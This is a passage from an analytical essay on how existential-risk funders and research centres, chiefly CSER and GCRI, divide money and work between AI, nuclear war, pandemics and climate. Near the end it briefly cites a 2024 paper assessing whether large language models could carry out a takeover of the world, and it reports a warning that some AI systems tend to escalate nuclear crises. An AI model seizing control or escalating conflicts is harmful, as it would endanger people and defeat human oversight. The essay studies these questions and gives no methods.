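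Two smaller funders in the movement take nuclear war much more seriously in practice. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $50 million in 2025. It doesn't publish a split by risk, but going into 2026 it had six grantmakers for AI and four for nuclear weapons. It also helped launch a $10 million consortium to revive nuclear philanthropy. Its public fund leans further towards AI. The fund's six grants in 2025 went mostly to AI policy and research, including work on whether AI could speed up the misuse of biology.

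Founders Pledge, a charity whose members promise part of their business proceeds to good causes, comes closest to reversing the usual order, in which AI comes first. The three newest grants listed by its *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*, all from October 2026, total 250,000 dollars and concern ways that a nuclear war might start. One pays for talks on AI in nuclear decisions, another for exercises on how fighting in space could escalate, and the third for a study of a neutral centre to track satellites. In 2024, the fund's managers arranged a larger grant of 2.5 million dollars to the Carnegie Endowment for a project called "Averting Armageddon".

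That needn't mean Founders Pledge ranks nuclear war above AI. It looks for work that other funders neglect, and Coefficient Giving spends hundreds of millions on AI, so a small fund could sensibly choose nuclear diplomacy even if it fully agreed with Ord. The grant for talks on AI in nuclear decisions could also go under either heading, so the division into columns can be arbitrary.

The Future of Life Institute's giving to AI is harder to count because so much of its work is campaigning. Its first large programme spent Musk's money on AI safety research, and it later gave roughly 4 million dollars for research on the effects of nuclear war. From 2017 to 2023, its annual award went to people who had helped to prevent nuclear war, ban biological weapons, end smallpox or save the ozone layer, and to the makers of two films about nuclear war. AI researchers first won it in 2024. By then the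 institute was best known for its open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024, nearly nineteen years after Bostrom founded it. Oxford's philosophy faculty had frozen its hiring and fundraising from 2020, and its staff gradually left. Lack of money wasn't the stated cause of the closure. Even this institute had a biosecurity group as well as AI researchers. Its AI governance team became an independent organisation in 2021, and in 2025 Tallinn's panel recommended 756,000 dollars for it. The institute's former members and their projects remain spread across the field.

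### Did the money follow the language models?

The success of language models can't have led the movement to rank AI first, because the ranking came well before the models worked well. Karnofsky's essay dates from 2016, two years before the first GPT model and six years before ChatGPT. Ord's table came out the same year as GPT-3, which few people outside the field had heard of at the time.

Todd (2021), in *How are resources in EA allocated across issues?*, estimates that the effective-altruism movement as a whole gave about 10 percent of its money to AI in 2019, 10 percent to biosecurity and 44 percent to global health. AI's share of the movement's people was larger than its share of the money. Todd, who wrote the estimates for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, asked readers to treat them as extremely rough, but global health would still be well ahead of AI in funding unless they badly undercounted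 AI.

In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, briefly became one of the largest donors to the field. According to a commenter on *Historical EA funding data* (2022), 30 million of its first 97 million dollars went to biosecurity and 20 million to AI. Nick Beckstead, who had moved from Bostrom's institute to Open Philanthropy, ran the fund. If contact with Bostrom reliably led people to spend most on AI, Beckstead's fund should have done so.

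| Grants (millions of dollars) | Year | AI | Biosecurity | AI's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole movement, estimated by Todd | 2019 | 40 | 41 | 49% |
| FTX Future Fund | 2022 | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| Coefficient Giving | 2024 | 168 | 30 | 85% |
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | 351 | 65 | 84% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | 29.4 | 2.6 | 92% |

The rows come from different donors, so part of the jump between 2022 and 2024 reflects who was still giving. The FTX fund, which favoured biosecurity, closed when FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its loss would have made the field look more devoted to AI even if the remaining donors had changed none of their grants.

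Tallinn's fund used to support a wider mix of causes, including nuclear risk and general disaster resilience, and AI was the largest topic but less dominant than it is now, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Some of the shift came from existing grantees switching to AI themselves. A rougher count, based on guesses at each grant's topic, puts AI at about $15 million of the $19 million granted in the 2024 round.

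Growth in AI funding hasn't generally come with cuts to biosecurity. The two DNA-security projects in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), SecureBio and SecureDNA, received 382,000 dollars that year and nearly six times as much a year later. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (Jacco, 2025), a quick breakdown of Open Philanthropy's funding, found that AI money had grown over five years while money for other catastrophic risks stayed about flat. Open Philanthropy's public records were incomplete for 2025, and Coefficient Giving's own figures show biosecurity funding more than doubling that year. A commenter on Jacco's analysis still wondered who was receiving the non-AI money, since the Future of Humanity Institute had closed and CSER and GCRI had shrunk.

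Most of the reasons Coefficient Giving cites for accelerating its AI giving concern AI itself, including rapid progress in what models can do, the rise of AI agents that write software, and the revenue growth of AI companies. It also wants grantees to be ready for a possible wave of new donors. It adds that better models made useful safety experiments easier to run, and that the field was now short of money and people rather than promising ideas. Its spending on technical safety research rose from 46 million dollars in 2024 to 157 million in 2025.

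Of the three original tests, the case for AI has weakened most on neglect, because a single funder now expects to commit over a billion dollars in a year. That change alone should have moved money towards preventing nuclear war or pandemics. Coefficient Giving is spending more on AI instead, so it must think the danger is nearer, or the work more useful, than it did in 2016.

Berger, who put AI third in 2014, is now Coefficient Giving's chief executive. In the March 2026 letter, Berger recalls at first doubting that AI work was as important or tractable as colleagues believed, then half-expecting progress to slow each year, which it never did. Berger had heard the arguments for over a decade but changed position much more once the models improved. The shared-evidence explanation predicts that sequence, though as the evidence emerged Berger was working in an organisation whose other leaders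 had made up their minds years before.

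## What does the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk work on?

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge studies AI, pandemics, climate change, volcanoes, nuclear weapons and societal collapse. AI accounts for perhaps a sixth of its work. That is odd, because Tallinn helped found the centre and paid its start-up costs, and his fund gave 86 percent of its 2025 money to AI. The other two founders partly explain the difference, as does a second Cambridge centre that took over much of the AI work.

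### Three founders

In 2011 the philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi to a conference dinner in Copenhagen with Tallinn, who told him he spent much of his time trying to persuade people to worry about AI, according to Hebden's *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (2015). When the University of Cambridge announced the centre in November 2012, Price recalled Tallinn saying that in pessimistic moments he rated an AI accident a likelier cause of his own death than cancer or heart disease. Price was struck that somebody so successful in the software industry took the danger seriously, so Tallinn's standing helped persuade him, as well as his arguments.

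Tallinn got the idea from the rationalist community. He read Yudkowsky's essays in 2009, after the sale of Skype, and became a donor to MIRI. He later co-founded the Future of Life Institute and invested early in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic. It was Tallinn who got Price to act, so Price's interest in AI risk goes back to Yudkowsky. The university's announcement traced the idea further back, to the Cambridge-trained mathematician I. J. Good, who predicted in a 1965 paper that an ultra-intelligent machine would set off an "intelligence explosion".

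Price introduced Tallinn to Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society. Rees had come to the subject by a different route. He took part in the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament as a student and in the 1980s joined the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discuss arms control (CSER 2021). The same tradition of politically active scientists produced the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

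Rees's 2003 book *Our Final Century* gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving to 2100. The dangers it covered included nuclear terrorism, engineered germs, runaway nanotechnology, climate change and physics experiments that might go wrong. Rees didn't give each danger a probability, but he was most willing to commit himself on biology, betting a thousand dollars that by 2020 a biological attack or laboratory mistake would cause a million casualties.

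Price and Tallinn argued that because brains prove that matter the size of a skull can think, it would be irresponsible to assume that computers will never do as well. Price compared humanity's possible future to that of gorillas, which are dying out because people control their surroundings, not because people hate them. He also said that if researchers ignored a real risk because it sounded like science fiction, their neglect would be an additional danger. The founders therefore filled the advisory board with eminent people, including Stephen Hawking, to counter what Price called "any perception of flakiness".

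CSER's website opened in June 2012, when the centre had no research staff, large grants or students to teach. The centre quickly took on a broad range of topics, including synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering, and Hebden credits Rees's influence for this breadth.

### Help from Oxford

After the announcement, Price contacted Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute about applying for grants together. In January 2013 they asked the European Research Council to fund a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk", to be led by Price, Rees, Bostrom and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta. The bid passed the first two rounds, and the team hoped to start hiring in spring 2014. But the first postdoctoral researchers arrived only in September 2015, according to CSER's *About us*, so the bid presumably failed.

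Two outsiders had helped to found CSER, but its first manager, Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Tallinn, a donor from Yudkowsky's circle, paid for part of ÓhÉigeartaigh's time so that he could write grant applications and organise lectures in Cambridge. Members of the effective-altruism movement also gave advice. Bostrom's institute regarded getting CSER going as one of its highest priorities, presumably because a Cambridge centre would make the subject more respectable.

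That respectability didn't bring money from the university itself. ÓhÉigeartaigh told Hebden that people wrongly expect a university to pay for a centre once famous people have set it up.

### Who paid for it

Most of the named donors since then have had little to do with effective altruism.

| Funder | When | What the money was for |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | 2012–13 | Start-up costs |
| Templeton World Charity Foundation | From about 2015, renewed by 2020 | Two general research programmes |
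| Leverhulme Trust | 2016 | £10 million over ten years for a separate AI centre |
| Isaac Newton Trust, with matching donors | 2019–24 | Continuing and expanding research |
| Future of Life Institute | 2023 | $1 million, used for a director's post |
| Carl Feinberg | 2025 | A multi-million-dollar endowment for a professorship |
| UK Research and Innovation | 2026 | A post helping civil servants to use research |

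Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute are the two funders with clear ties to effective altruism. CSER didn't name its 2019 matching donors, who could have included others with such ties. The Isaac Newton Trust is a Cambridge research charity, and UK Research and Innovation distributes government money. Feinberg, a software entrepreneur, came to CSER through his friendship with Rees. In the University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation*, he worries about "AI run amok", but also about pandemics, nuclear confrontation, climate change and a solar flare that takes out the electricity grid.

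The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded two broad programmes at the centre. The first, "Managing Extreme Technological Risk", covered biological, environmental and AI risks, which the foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk with the University of Cambridge* (2021) describes as the most pressing threats. The second, "A Science of Global Risk", led by Rees, built on the first and aimed to study global risks as a whole.

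CSER's hires closely followed its grants. In early 2020 it reported filling three posts with Templeton's money. Lara Mani had written a doctorate on video games that teach people about volcanoes, Clarissa Rios Rojas was a molecular biologist working on public policy, and Catherine Richards was an engineer who would assist Rees part-time. A separate grant on types of artificial general intelligence, AI able to do a very wide range of tasks, paid for John Burden, a computer scientist. This is what we would expect if funders select the topics, except that Templeton, the larger funder, widened their range.

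The director's post is a partial exception. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns mainly on AI, gave CSER a million dollars, which let it offer a director five years of funding, according to the institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023). CSER chose Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia University rather than an AI specialist. He had run a research programme on planetary threats such as nuclear war.

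### How the work divides

CSER lists its research under seven headings on its *Events* page: systemic risk, biology and biotechnology, AI, the environment, global justice, and the two Templeton programmes. AI is one of the seven, but the headings are a poor guide to how much work CSER does on each subject.

CSER studies systemic risk because a shock in one place can set off failures elsewhere, yet specialists usually study AI, biotechnology, climate change and nuclear war separately. One CSER paper modelled the western Roman Empire over a thousand years, using equations that linked the size of its army, its territory and the amount of precious metal in its coins. In this model, the best policy under Marcus Aurelius would have been to stop debasing the coinage and shrink both the army and the empire.

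In biology, CSER opened a seminar series in early 2015 with a debate about experiments that make bird flu transmissible between mammals. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, calculated that a year of this research at one laboratory would cause at least 2,000 deaths on average, equivalent to a one in 500,000 chance of an escaped virus killing a billion people. Derek Smith of Cambridge, who had worked on the original experiments, replied that the knowledge was necessary to judge whether to spend millions preparing for a natural pandemic. CSER has since run workshops to spot worrying advances in biological engineering, and presented the results of the first at a meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention.

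Some of this work departs from Rees's early emphasis. At the centre's tenth-anniversary panel, Lalitha Sundaram, a synthetic biologist on its staff, said that a lone bioterrorist was currently very unlikely to kill large numbers of people. The panellists thought bioterrorism had perhaps received too much attention over the previous twenty years, and pointed out that states had run the largest biological weapons programmes.

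On the environment, CSER helped organise workshops at the Vatican whose results contributed to the Pope's 2015 letter on climate change. One of its researchers, Ellen Quigley, advised large investors on responsible investment.

CSER's ethicists have also defended concern about extinction without counting future lives. In one paper, they argue that letting humanity die out, even if everyone alive agreed to it, would wrong people in the past who sacrificed themselves for later generations. Unlike Bostrom's calculation with 10^16 future lives, this argument gives no special weight to whichever risk is most likely to kill everyone a few centuries early. It mostly explains why extinction would be wrong and offers little help in ranking the causes.

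Much of the research concerns how to study risk. Fifty-one volunteers screened 10,001 abstracts in ten months for a bibliography of existential risk that is partly updated by machine learning. Another study reviewed the methods behind published probabilities of catastrophe and found that people in the field often rely on estimates made by applying those methods badly. CSER reported this work before Ord's table of risks came out, but the criticism applies to any ranking based on such estimates.

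A count gives a better idea of the proportions. In early 2020 CSER listed six papers and six policy reports from the previous four months. Sorting each one by its main subject, judged from its title and any summary, gives this result:

| Main subject | Papers and reports |
|---|---|
| Global risk in general, including methods and governance | 5 |
| AI | 2 |
| Environment and disasters | 2 |
| Ethics of extinction | 1 |
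| Collapse of societies | 1 |
| Privacy and personalised targeting | 1 |

Two of the twelve items (17 percent) are about AI, or three (25 percent) if the report on targeting counts. Twelve items are too few to give a precise share, and none is about biology, although the centre was plainly working on it.

The pattern among staff was similar five years later. In January 2025 CSER had nine research associates and senior research associates, not counting managers and assistants. Only one, Shahar Avin, worked mainly on AI. The count rises to two if it includes Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who writes on the ethics of mathematics and its uses in AI.

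### A climate paper and an AI report

In *Climate Endgame*, a 2022 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Luke Kemp, then at CSER, and ten co-authors argued that scientists had badly neglected the worst cases of warming. Ord gave climate change only a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Kemp and his co-authors called for research on whether it could cause mass extinctions, how it could kill or sicken people on a huge scale, how vulnerable societies are to a chain of crises, and how these dangers would combine with others such as war. By one estimate in the paper, about two billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, up from around 30 million now, if emissions and populations keep growing strongly.

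The paper doesn't claim that climate change will probably end humanity. ÓhÉigeartaigh summed up the centre's approach well at the anniversary panel. He said it was wrong to ask how climate change could kill everyone, and better to ask how it could make the world much less safe. Rees argued for studying outcomes that might be less than 5 percent likely but twenty times worse than expected. At exactly 5 percent, such an outcome would contribute 0.05 × 20 = 1 unit of expected harm, against 0.95 from all the ordinary outcomes together, so a study that ignored it would miss about half of the expected harm.

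CSER researchers once doubted that they could add much to climate research because they were a small group in a large field, which is the effective altruists' argument from neglectedness. They changed their minds after finding that their work on extreme scenarios, investment and fossil fuels seemed to make a difference.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) is one of the centre's best-known contributions on AI. Avin and Miles Brundage, who was at the Future of Humanity Institute, led a group of 26 authors. The University of Cambridge's *Existential risk* connects the report with CSER's use of structured expert elicitation, a method of consulting experts that limits the effect of their individual biases. The report looked about five years ahead and divided the threats into digital (such as automated hacking), physical (such as the misuse of drones) and political (such as convincing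 fake videos). It recommended that AI researchers consider misuse before they publish and borrow practices from computer security, where people who find a flaw often warn the software's maker before telling the public.

The attackers in all these cases are people, so the report can reasonably be counted as AI research, but it isn't evidence that CSER feared AI takeover. The other lead author came from Bostrom's institute, so the report isn't a wholly separate Cambridge view of AI.

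### The AI centre next door

CSER's founders brought more AI work to Cambridge than its own numbers show. In 2016 CSER launched the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a joint project with Oxford and the University of California, Berkeley. The £10 million in funding came from a trust that the soap manufacturer William Lever endowed in his will. ÓhÉigeartaigh helped set up the new centre and now directs AI: Futures and Responsibility, a programme on the long-term and extreme effects of AI that the two Cambridge centres run together. CSER also lists Burden and Jess Whittlestone, another AI researcher, as former staff.

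Both centres have belonged to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity since 2023, along with the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, which studies how to combine human and machine intelligence. In May 2026, the first fifteen names alphabetically on the institute's *Academic staff* list included eight people at the Leverhulme Centre, five at the Centre for Human-Inspired AI and two at CSER. The list omits some of CSER's people, so the real gap between CSER and the Leverhulme Centre is smaller. Still, adding those eight Leverhulme staff to CSER's nine researchers of 2025 would raise AI's share of the total from one in nine to nine in seventeen.

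That figure overstates concern about AI takeover. The Leverhulme Centre also studies discrimination by algorithms, machine consciousness, automated warfare and AI's effects on democracy, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Our Research*. Many people who work on these subjects don't think AI will escape human control. So Cambridge does a lot of research on AI, but much less of it concerns the danger Tallinn described to Price than the staff list suggests.

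CSER also helped spread concern about AI well beyond Cambridge. It co-organised the 2015 Puerto Rico conference that changed Open Philanthropy's view of AI. Some of the organisers had come to the subject through Jaan Tallinn.

### The centre since 2023

Connelly left after about a year and a half to become vice dean for AI initiatives at Columbia. S. M. Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki, took over in March 2025. She works on nuclear war, climate change and the ways AI might weaken humanity's ability to manage catastrophic risks. In May 2026 CSER launched a course and free textbook on nuclear weapons that she had developed with colleagues. They include AI as something that could make nuclear war more likely. In the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines*, Amadae warns that leaders who have only about fifteen minutes to respond to an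 attack might defer to AI systems, some of which tend to escalate quickly.

Other recent hiring has been similarly broad. Charlotte Hammer, an infectious disease epidemiologist, joined as an assistant professor in January 2025 and started a research group. In June 2026 the centre advertised for a researcher on environmental catastrophe. The themes of its 2026 conference were climate breakdown, technology and AI, and health security.

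CSER has also started to train students. According to the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk)*, CSER's master's course in Global Risk and Resilience was to be the world's first full-time postgraduate course in existential risk studies, with a first intake planned for October 2025. Graduates of such a course could weaken a founder effect, since they will learn about several risks from several kinds of specialist instead of picking up the subject on web forums, although the department teaching them also has its own history.

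### How independent is it?

Tallinn was the only one of CSER's three founders who came from the rationalist or effective-altruist world, but he got the others interested in acting on AI, and the centre could hardly have done without his money. Later funding was much more mixed, and the Feinberg endowment, from a donor whom Rees brought in, will give the centre some permanent income.

The centre's staff have always had ties to effective altruism, but as a group they don't belong to it. Three of them spoke at an effective-altruist conference in London in October 2019. The day after it ended, the centre's weekly seminar was an introduction to effective altruism, which suggests that some colleagues were unfamiliar with it. Kemp later wrote *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field's founding ideas, with Carla Zoe Cremer. Seth Baum, who co-founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, sits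 on CSER's advisory board, and ÓhÉigeartaigh advises Baum's institute. Because of these ties, agreement between the two bodies shouldn't count as two fully independent judgements.

CSER took the term "existential risk" from Bostrom's work, but it departs furthest from him in how it defines its subject. It says it studies risks that could lead to human extinction or civilisational collapse. That includes collapses from which people would later recover, which Bostrom's definition excludes. Ord's estimates exclude them too, so a researcher could accept all of those estimates and still reasonably spend a career at CSER studying volcanoes.

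### A different ranking, or a university's incentives?

CSER has no official ranking of risks to compare with Ord's. When a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum raised the relative importance of its projects, the CSER researcher who wrote *A primer and some reflections on recent CSER work* replied that they had no well-thought-out view on it. The researcher added that donors commonly support some of the centre's themes and not others. The centre's mix of projects therefore needn't reflect anyone's judgement of which risk is greatest.

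Being part of a university also pushes the centre towards breadth. In early 2026 it was looking for an assistant professor who would either bring in a new area or fit well with its existing work, and who could teach on the master's course in global risk, which needs people who know about several risks. Pay matters too, since an AI specialist could earn several times more at an AI company than the £37,694 to £46,049 a year offered for the environmental post. Even a director who thought AI was by far the greatest threat might still end up with a staff much like CSER's.

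These incentives can't fully explain the centre's broad agenda, because Rees's interests had already broadened it by 2012, before the centre had a course to teach or grant requirements to meet. But Price worried about seeming flaky from the beginning, and a programme that included climate change and pandemics must have looked more respectable than one about intelligent machines alone.

CSER's appointments since 2022 don't show which of the two explanations is right. If its staff had come to rank AI first and were free to act on it, they should have shifted towards AI after the success of language models. Instead the centre appointed a historian, a scholar of nuclear war and an epidemiologist. But the Leverhulme Centre, in the same institute, already works on AI, so someone who put AI first could still have made those appointments, just as Founders Pledge can pay for nuclear diplomacy while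 Coefficient Giving pays for AI.

Barnett's test raises a similar difficulty, because we could have predicted most of this portfolio knowing only that the founders were an AI campaigner, a philosopher and an astronomer worried about germs and bombs. CSER's breadth is therefore weak evidence against putting AI first, and Tallinn's part in founding it is weak evidence in favour. The turn to climate research is slightly better evidence, because the researchers first accepted the argument for leaving climate to others, then rejected it after trying the work themselves.

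## What does the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute work on?

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) set out in 2011 to study all the major threats to humanity together. It is an independent American think tank that has never had more than five core staff, so one donor can change what it works on. About a third of its academic articles are on AI, and most of those were published while Gordon Irlam, a technology entrepreneur, was paying for AI research.

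### Two risk analysts

Seth Baum, one of the two founders, studied optics, mathematics and electrical engineering before he turned to geography. According to Baum's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), his 2012 doctorate at Pennsylvania State University was about discounting in climate economics. Discounting means giving harm less weight because it is far away or in the future. At a rate of 3 percent a year, a disaster a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as the same disaster today. Work on discounting requires deciding how much distant generations matter, so Baum had a reason to think about the long-term future that didn't depend on Bostrom.

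Baum also had friends at graduate school who studied the possibility of life elsewhere in the universe. In 2009 he and Jacob Haqq-Misra suggested that the difficulty of living sustainably might explain why nobody has detected an alien civilisation. A year later he published a paper called "Is humanity doomed?"

According to GCRI, its other founder, Tony Barrett, met Baum at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis, the main professional body for people who estimate risks. Their early joint work included a 2013 model of how a false alarm could start a nuclear war between the United States and Russia.

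Neither founder came out of effective altruism, but Baum had long-standing ties to people who worried about AI. In January 2011, he published a survey of experts on when AI might reach human level, with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel. From 2012 to 2016 he was affiliated with the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which Bostrom co-founded.

AI wasn't Baum's main worry, though. In GiveWell's interview notes, *A Conversation with Seth Baum on October 2, 2013* (2013), he expects environmental risk to get worse and nuclear risk to keep falling as arsenals shrink. He mentions AI mainly as something the US Department of Defense might be persuaded to make safer, but cautions that the risk is speculative and the department may prefer more tangible goals.

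### Every risk in one study

GCRI's central idea is "integrated assessment", which Baum and Barrett set out in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (2017). They wanted a single analysis that would estimate the total risk and find the best opportunities to reduce it, rather than separate studies of nuclear war, pandemics and so on. CSER's *Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk and AI with Seth Baum*, the abstract for a talk he gave in Cambridge, calls this GCRI's flagship project and describes a mix of quantitative risk analysis and qualitative reasoning.

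The risks are studied together mainly because reducing one can increase another. Deflecting asteroids with nuclear explosives might prevent a catastrophic impact, but it would also give countries a reason to keep nuclear weapons. Baum compared the two effects in a 2019 paper. An earlier paper considered what would happen if a war or pandemic stopped countries that were cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. The particles would soon fall out, and the warming they had hidden would return quickly, when the survivors were least able to cope.

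Baum's most controversial paper came from the same way of thinking. Smoke from cities burned in a large nuclear war could block sunlight and ruin harvests worldwide, so in 2015 he asked whether countries could deter their enemies with non-nuclear weapons. He discussed biological weapons as one option, which drew strong objections, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, where he had a column, hosted a debate about it.

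GCRI doesn't publish a ranking of the risks. It said in its plans for 2019 that it worked across several risks to look for the best opportunities and lacked the capacity to cover them all. Baum also distrusts the numbers a ranking would need. When he and his colleagues estimated the yearly chance of an accidental US–Russian nuclear war, their answers spanned several orders of magnitude, even though nuclear war is far better understood than AI takeover.

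Baum reviewed *The Precipice*, in which Ord put the existential risk from AI at 1 in 10 and from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000. According to GCRI's *2022 Annual Report*, Baum admired the scholarship but thought Ord was wrong to consider only the most extreme disasters and too confident that civilisation would recover from lesser ones. He also objected to how Ord used quantitative risk analysis.

The chance of recovery matters a lot for nuclear war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nuclear war has a 5 percent chance of wrecking civilisation this century. If there is a 1 in 50 chance that survivors would fail to rebuild, the existential risk is 1 in 1,000, the same as Ord's figure for nuclear war. If that chance is 1 in 5, the risk is 1 in 100. Ord's estimate for AI would still be ten times as high, so doubts about recovery narrow the gap without necessarily changing which risk is larger.

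### Who has paid for GCRI

Baum's CV lists the year, donor and size of GCRI's larger grants. The table combines grants from the same donor for the same purpose. It leaves out Baum's personal awards and two projects he did for other organisations.

| Year | Donor | Purpose | Dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens | None stated | 8,400 |
| 2012 | Skoll Global Threats Fund | Climate social science | 8,658 |
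| 2013–16 | US Department of Homeland Security | Catastrophic risks from new technologies | 135,000 |
| 2014–15 | Global Challenges Foundation | Reports on global risk and nuclear war | 58,000 |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | Safe development of artificial superintelligence | 100,000 |
| 2015–16 | US Department of Homeland Security | Cybersecurity | 50,000 |
| 2017 | Gordon Irlam's foundation | Geopolitics of AI | 15,000 |
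| 2018 | Gordon Irlam's foundation | Interviews about artificial general intelligence projects | 60,000 |
| 2018 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | None stated | 25,000 |
| 2018–22 | Gordon Irlam's foundation | AI projects, in four yearly grants | 900,000 |
| 2020–21 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | None stated | 397,000 |
| 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | None stated | 53,000 |

The grants total $1,810,058. Of that, $1,075,000, or 59 percent, came from grants whose stated purpose names AI or superintelligence. Irlam gave $975,000 of the AI money, and the Future of Life Institute gave the other $100,000 from the programme that Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy funded. AI grants made up 28 percent of the money up to 2016 and 70 percent from 2017 to 2022. The one grant since then has no stated topic.

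The list is incomplete because Baum includes only "select major items". The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry, *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute*, puts GCRI's income from the Survival and Flourishing Fund at nearly $450,000 by June 2022, compared with $397,000 in the CV. The list also omits small individual donations. If none of these donations was for AI, the true AI share would be a little lower.

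Most of the money came from people with ties to effective altruism. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, as did the Berkeley initiative, which gave the fund its first $2 million. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Together with Irlam, these donors supplied 86 percent of the total. Up to 2014, GCRI's funding came in small sums from the Department of Homeland Security, the Skoll fund and others and totaled about $105,000, so it could survive without the movement's donors but could hardly grow.

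Not all donors close to effective altruism wanted AI research, however. Tallinn's fund now gives most of its money to AI, but it has given GCRI $450,000 that wasn't restricted to any particular risk.

### Gordon Irlam

Gordon Irlam was working out which causes deserve money years before effective altruism had a name. *Gordon Irlam* (2014), the notes of an interview by Katja Grace of MIRI, describes his one-man website, the Back of the Envelope Guide to Philanthropy, which was then about ten years old. For each cause, Irlam estimates the size of the problem and the cost of addressing it, using whatever figures he can find in a few hours. He then calculates a "leverage factor", the number of dollars of benefit to society from each dollar spent. Almost all of his foundation's spending, about $200,000 a year, depended on the guide.

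Hostile AI ranked first, with a leverage factor between 100,000 and 11,000,000. The calculation is rough, since the top of that range is 110 times the bottom, but even the bottom would beat nearly any other charity. Climate change scored badly because the costs are so high. The same reasoning from scale and neglectedness led Open Philanthropy to AI, and Irlam seems to have done it at least partly independently. However, it isn't clear when AI joined the guide, and by 2014 he could have drawn on plenty of writing by Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

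By then Irlam was a member of Giving What We Can and had been in touch with GiveWell, but he thought both focused too narrowly on problems in poor countries. He had written a guest post in 2012 for 80,000 Hours, effective altruism's careers charity. So Irlam is best described as an early sympathiser who brought his own method. The guide had little influence. It got one or two visitors a day, and Irlam knew of no other philanthropist who used it.

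### Did the topics follow the money?

To check whether AI funding led to AI papers, the count below groups the academic articles on GCRI's *Publications* page by the year listed for each. An article counts as being on AI if its title names AI, artificial general intelligence, superintelligence, robotics or large language models. The last period includes three forthcoming papers announced in 2024, two on AI and one on another subject.

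| Period | Articles | On AI | Share | On AI, by date of first announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–16 | 19 | 0 | 0% | 3 of 23 (13%) |
| 2017–22 | 33 | 20 | 61% | 17 of 32 (53%) |
| 2023 onwards | 10 | 2 | 20% | 2 of 7 (29%) |

The last column corrects for slow publishing. *Updates* (Baum, 2026), a dated log of Baum's work, first mentions three of the AI papers listed under 2017 in entries from September 2015 to July 2016. Four papers on other subjects also came out later than their first mention in the log, and moving all seven to the earlier dates makes the change less abrupt. With or without this correction, AI was a small part of the work, then more than half, then a small part again.

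The rise and fall match the grants well. In July 2016 Baum wrote in the log that he was mostly writing AI papers with the Future of Life Institute's money, and a month later that he was moving from "a block of research on AI" back to general risks. According to GCRI, Irlam's gift for 2019 mainly paid for the time of Baum and his colleague Robert de Neufville. The planned projects included corporate governance of AI, collective action on AI and whether AI ethics favours humans too much, and a paper on each appeared in 2021. GCRI attributed its heavy concentration on AI to Irlam's funding in its *2021 Annual Report* (2021), and again a year later.

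Funding influenced the other topics too. The Global Challenges Foundation paid for a first assessment of the probability and effects of nuclear war in 2015. In 2018, GCRI published a model of the probability, based on 60 historical incidents including the Cuban Missile Crisis, and a model of the effects.

But the interest in AI came before the funding. Baum's survey with the Goertzels appeared four years before GCRI's first AI grant, and in 2013 he wrote an article asking whether AI was the defining issue for humanity. He announced a paper with Barrett in September 2015, only two months after news of the Future of Life Institute's grant, so they had probably started it earlier. Irlam gave the larger sums after several AI papers were out, and explained the gift for 2019 by praising the work GCRI had done on a very small budget. The papers helped to attract the money, which then paid for many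 more.

The years since 2022 make it easier to tell the explanations apart. If GCRI had been responding mainly to evidence about AI, the AI share of its articles should have grown after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Instead it fell from 61 percent to 20 percent after the last of Irlam's listed grants. Russia's invasion of Ukraine is another possible cause, since it led GCRI to spend more time on nuclear war and on talking to the public. The last period has only ten articles, so two or three more on AI would make the fall much smaller.

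Irlam's money also funded less work on AI takeover than his ranking of hostile AI might suggest. Seven of the 20 AI titles from 2017 to 2022 mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence, and six of those are from 2017 and 2018, before the large yearly grants could have had much effect. Later titles are mostly about ethics and governance, including certification schemes for AI and the moral standing of animals and ecosystems. The main exception is a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries trying to build artificial general intelligence. GCRI's 2017 survey had found 45, though its methods improved between the two surveys.

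Some of Irlam's money paid for Barrett to start advising the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2021 on its framework for managing AI risks. Barrett wanted the framework to cover catastrophic risks. The work soon attracted other funding, and he continued it from posts at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

### Could a language model take over?

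GCRI's most direct contribution to the debate about AI takeover appeared after Irlam's listed grants had ended. *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) compared what an AI system might need to seize control of the world with what existing models could do. Its acknowledgements mention no funder.

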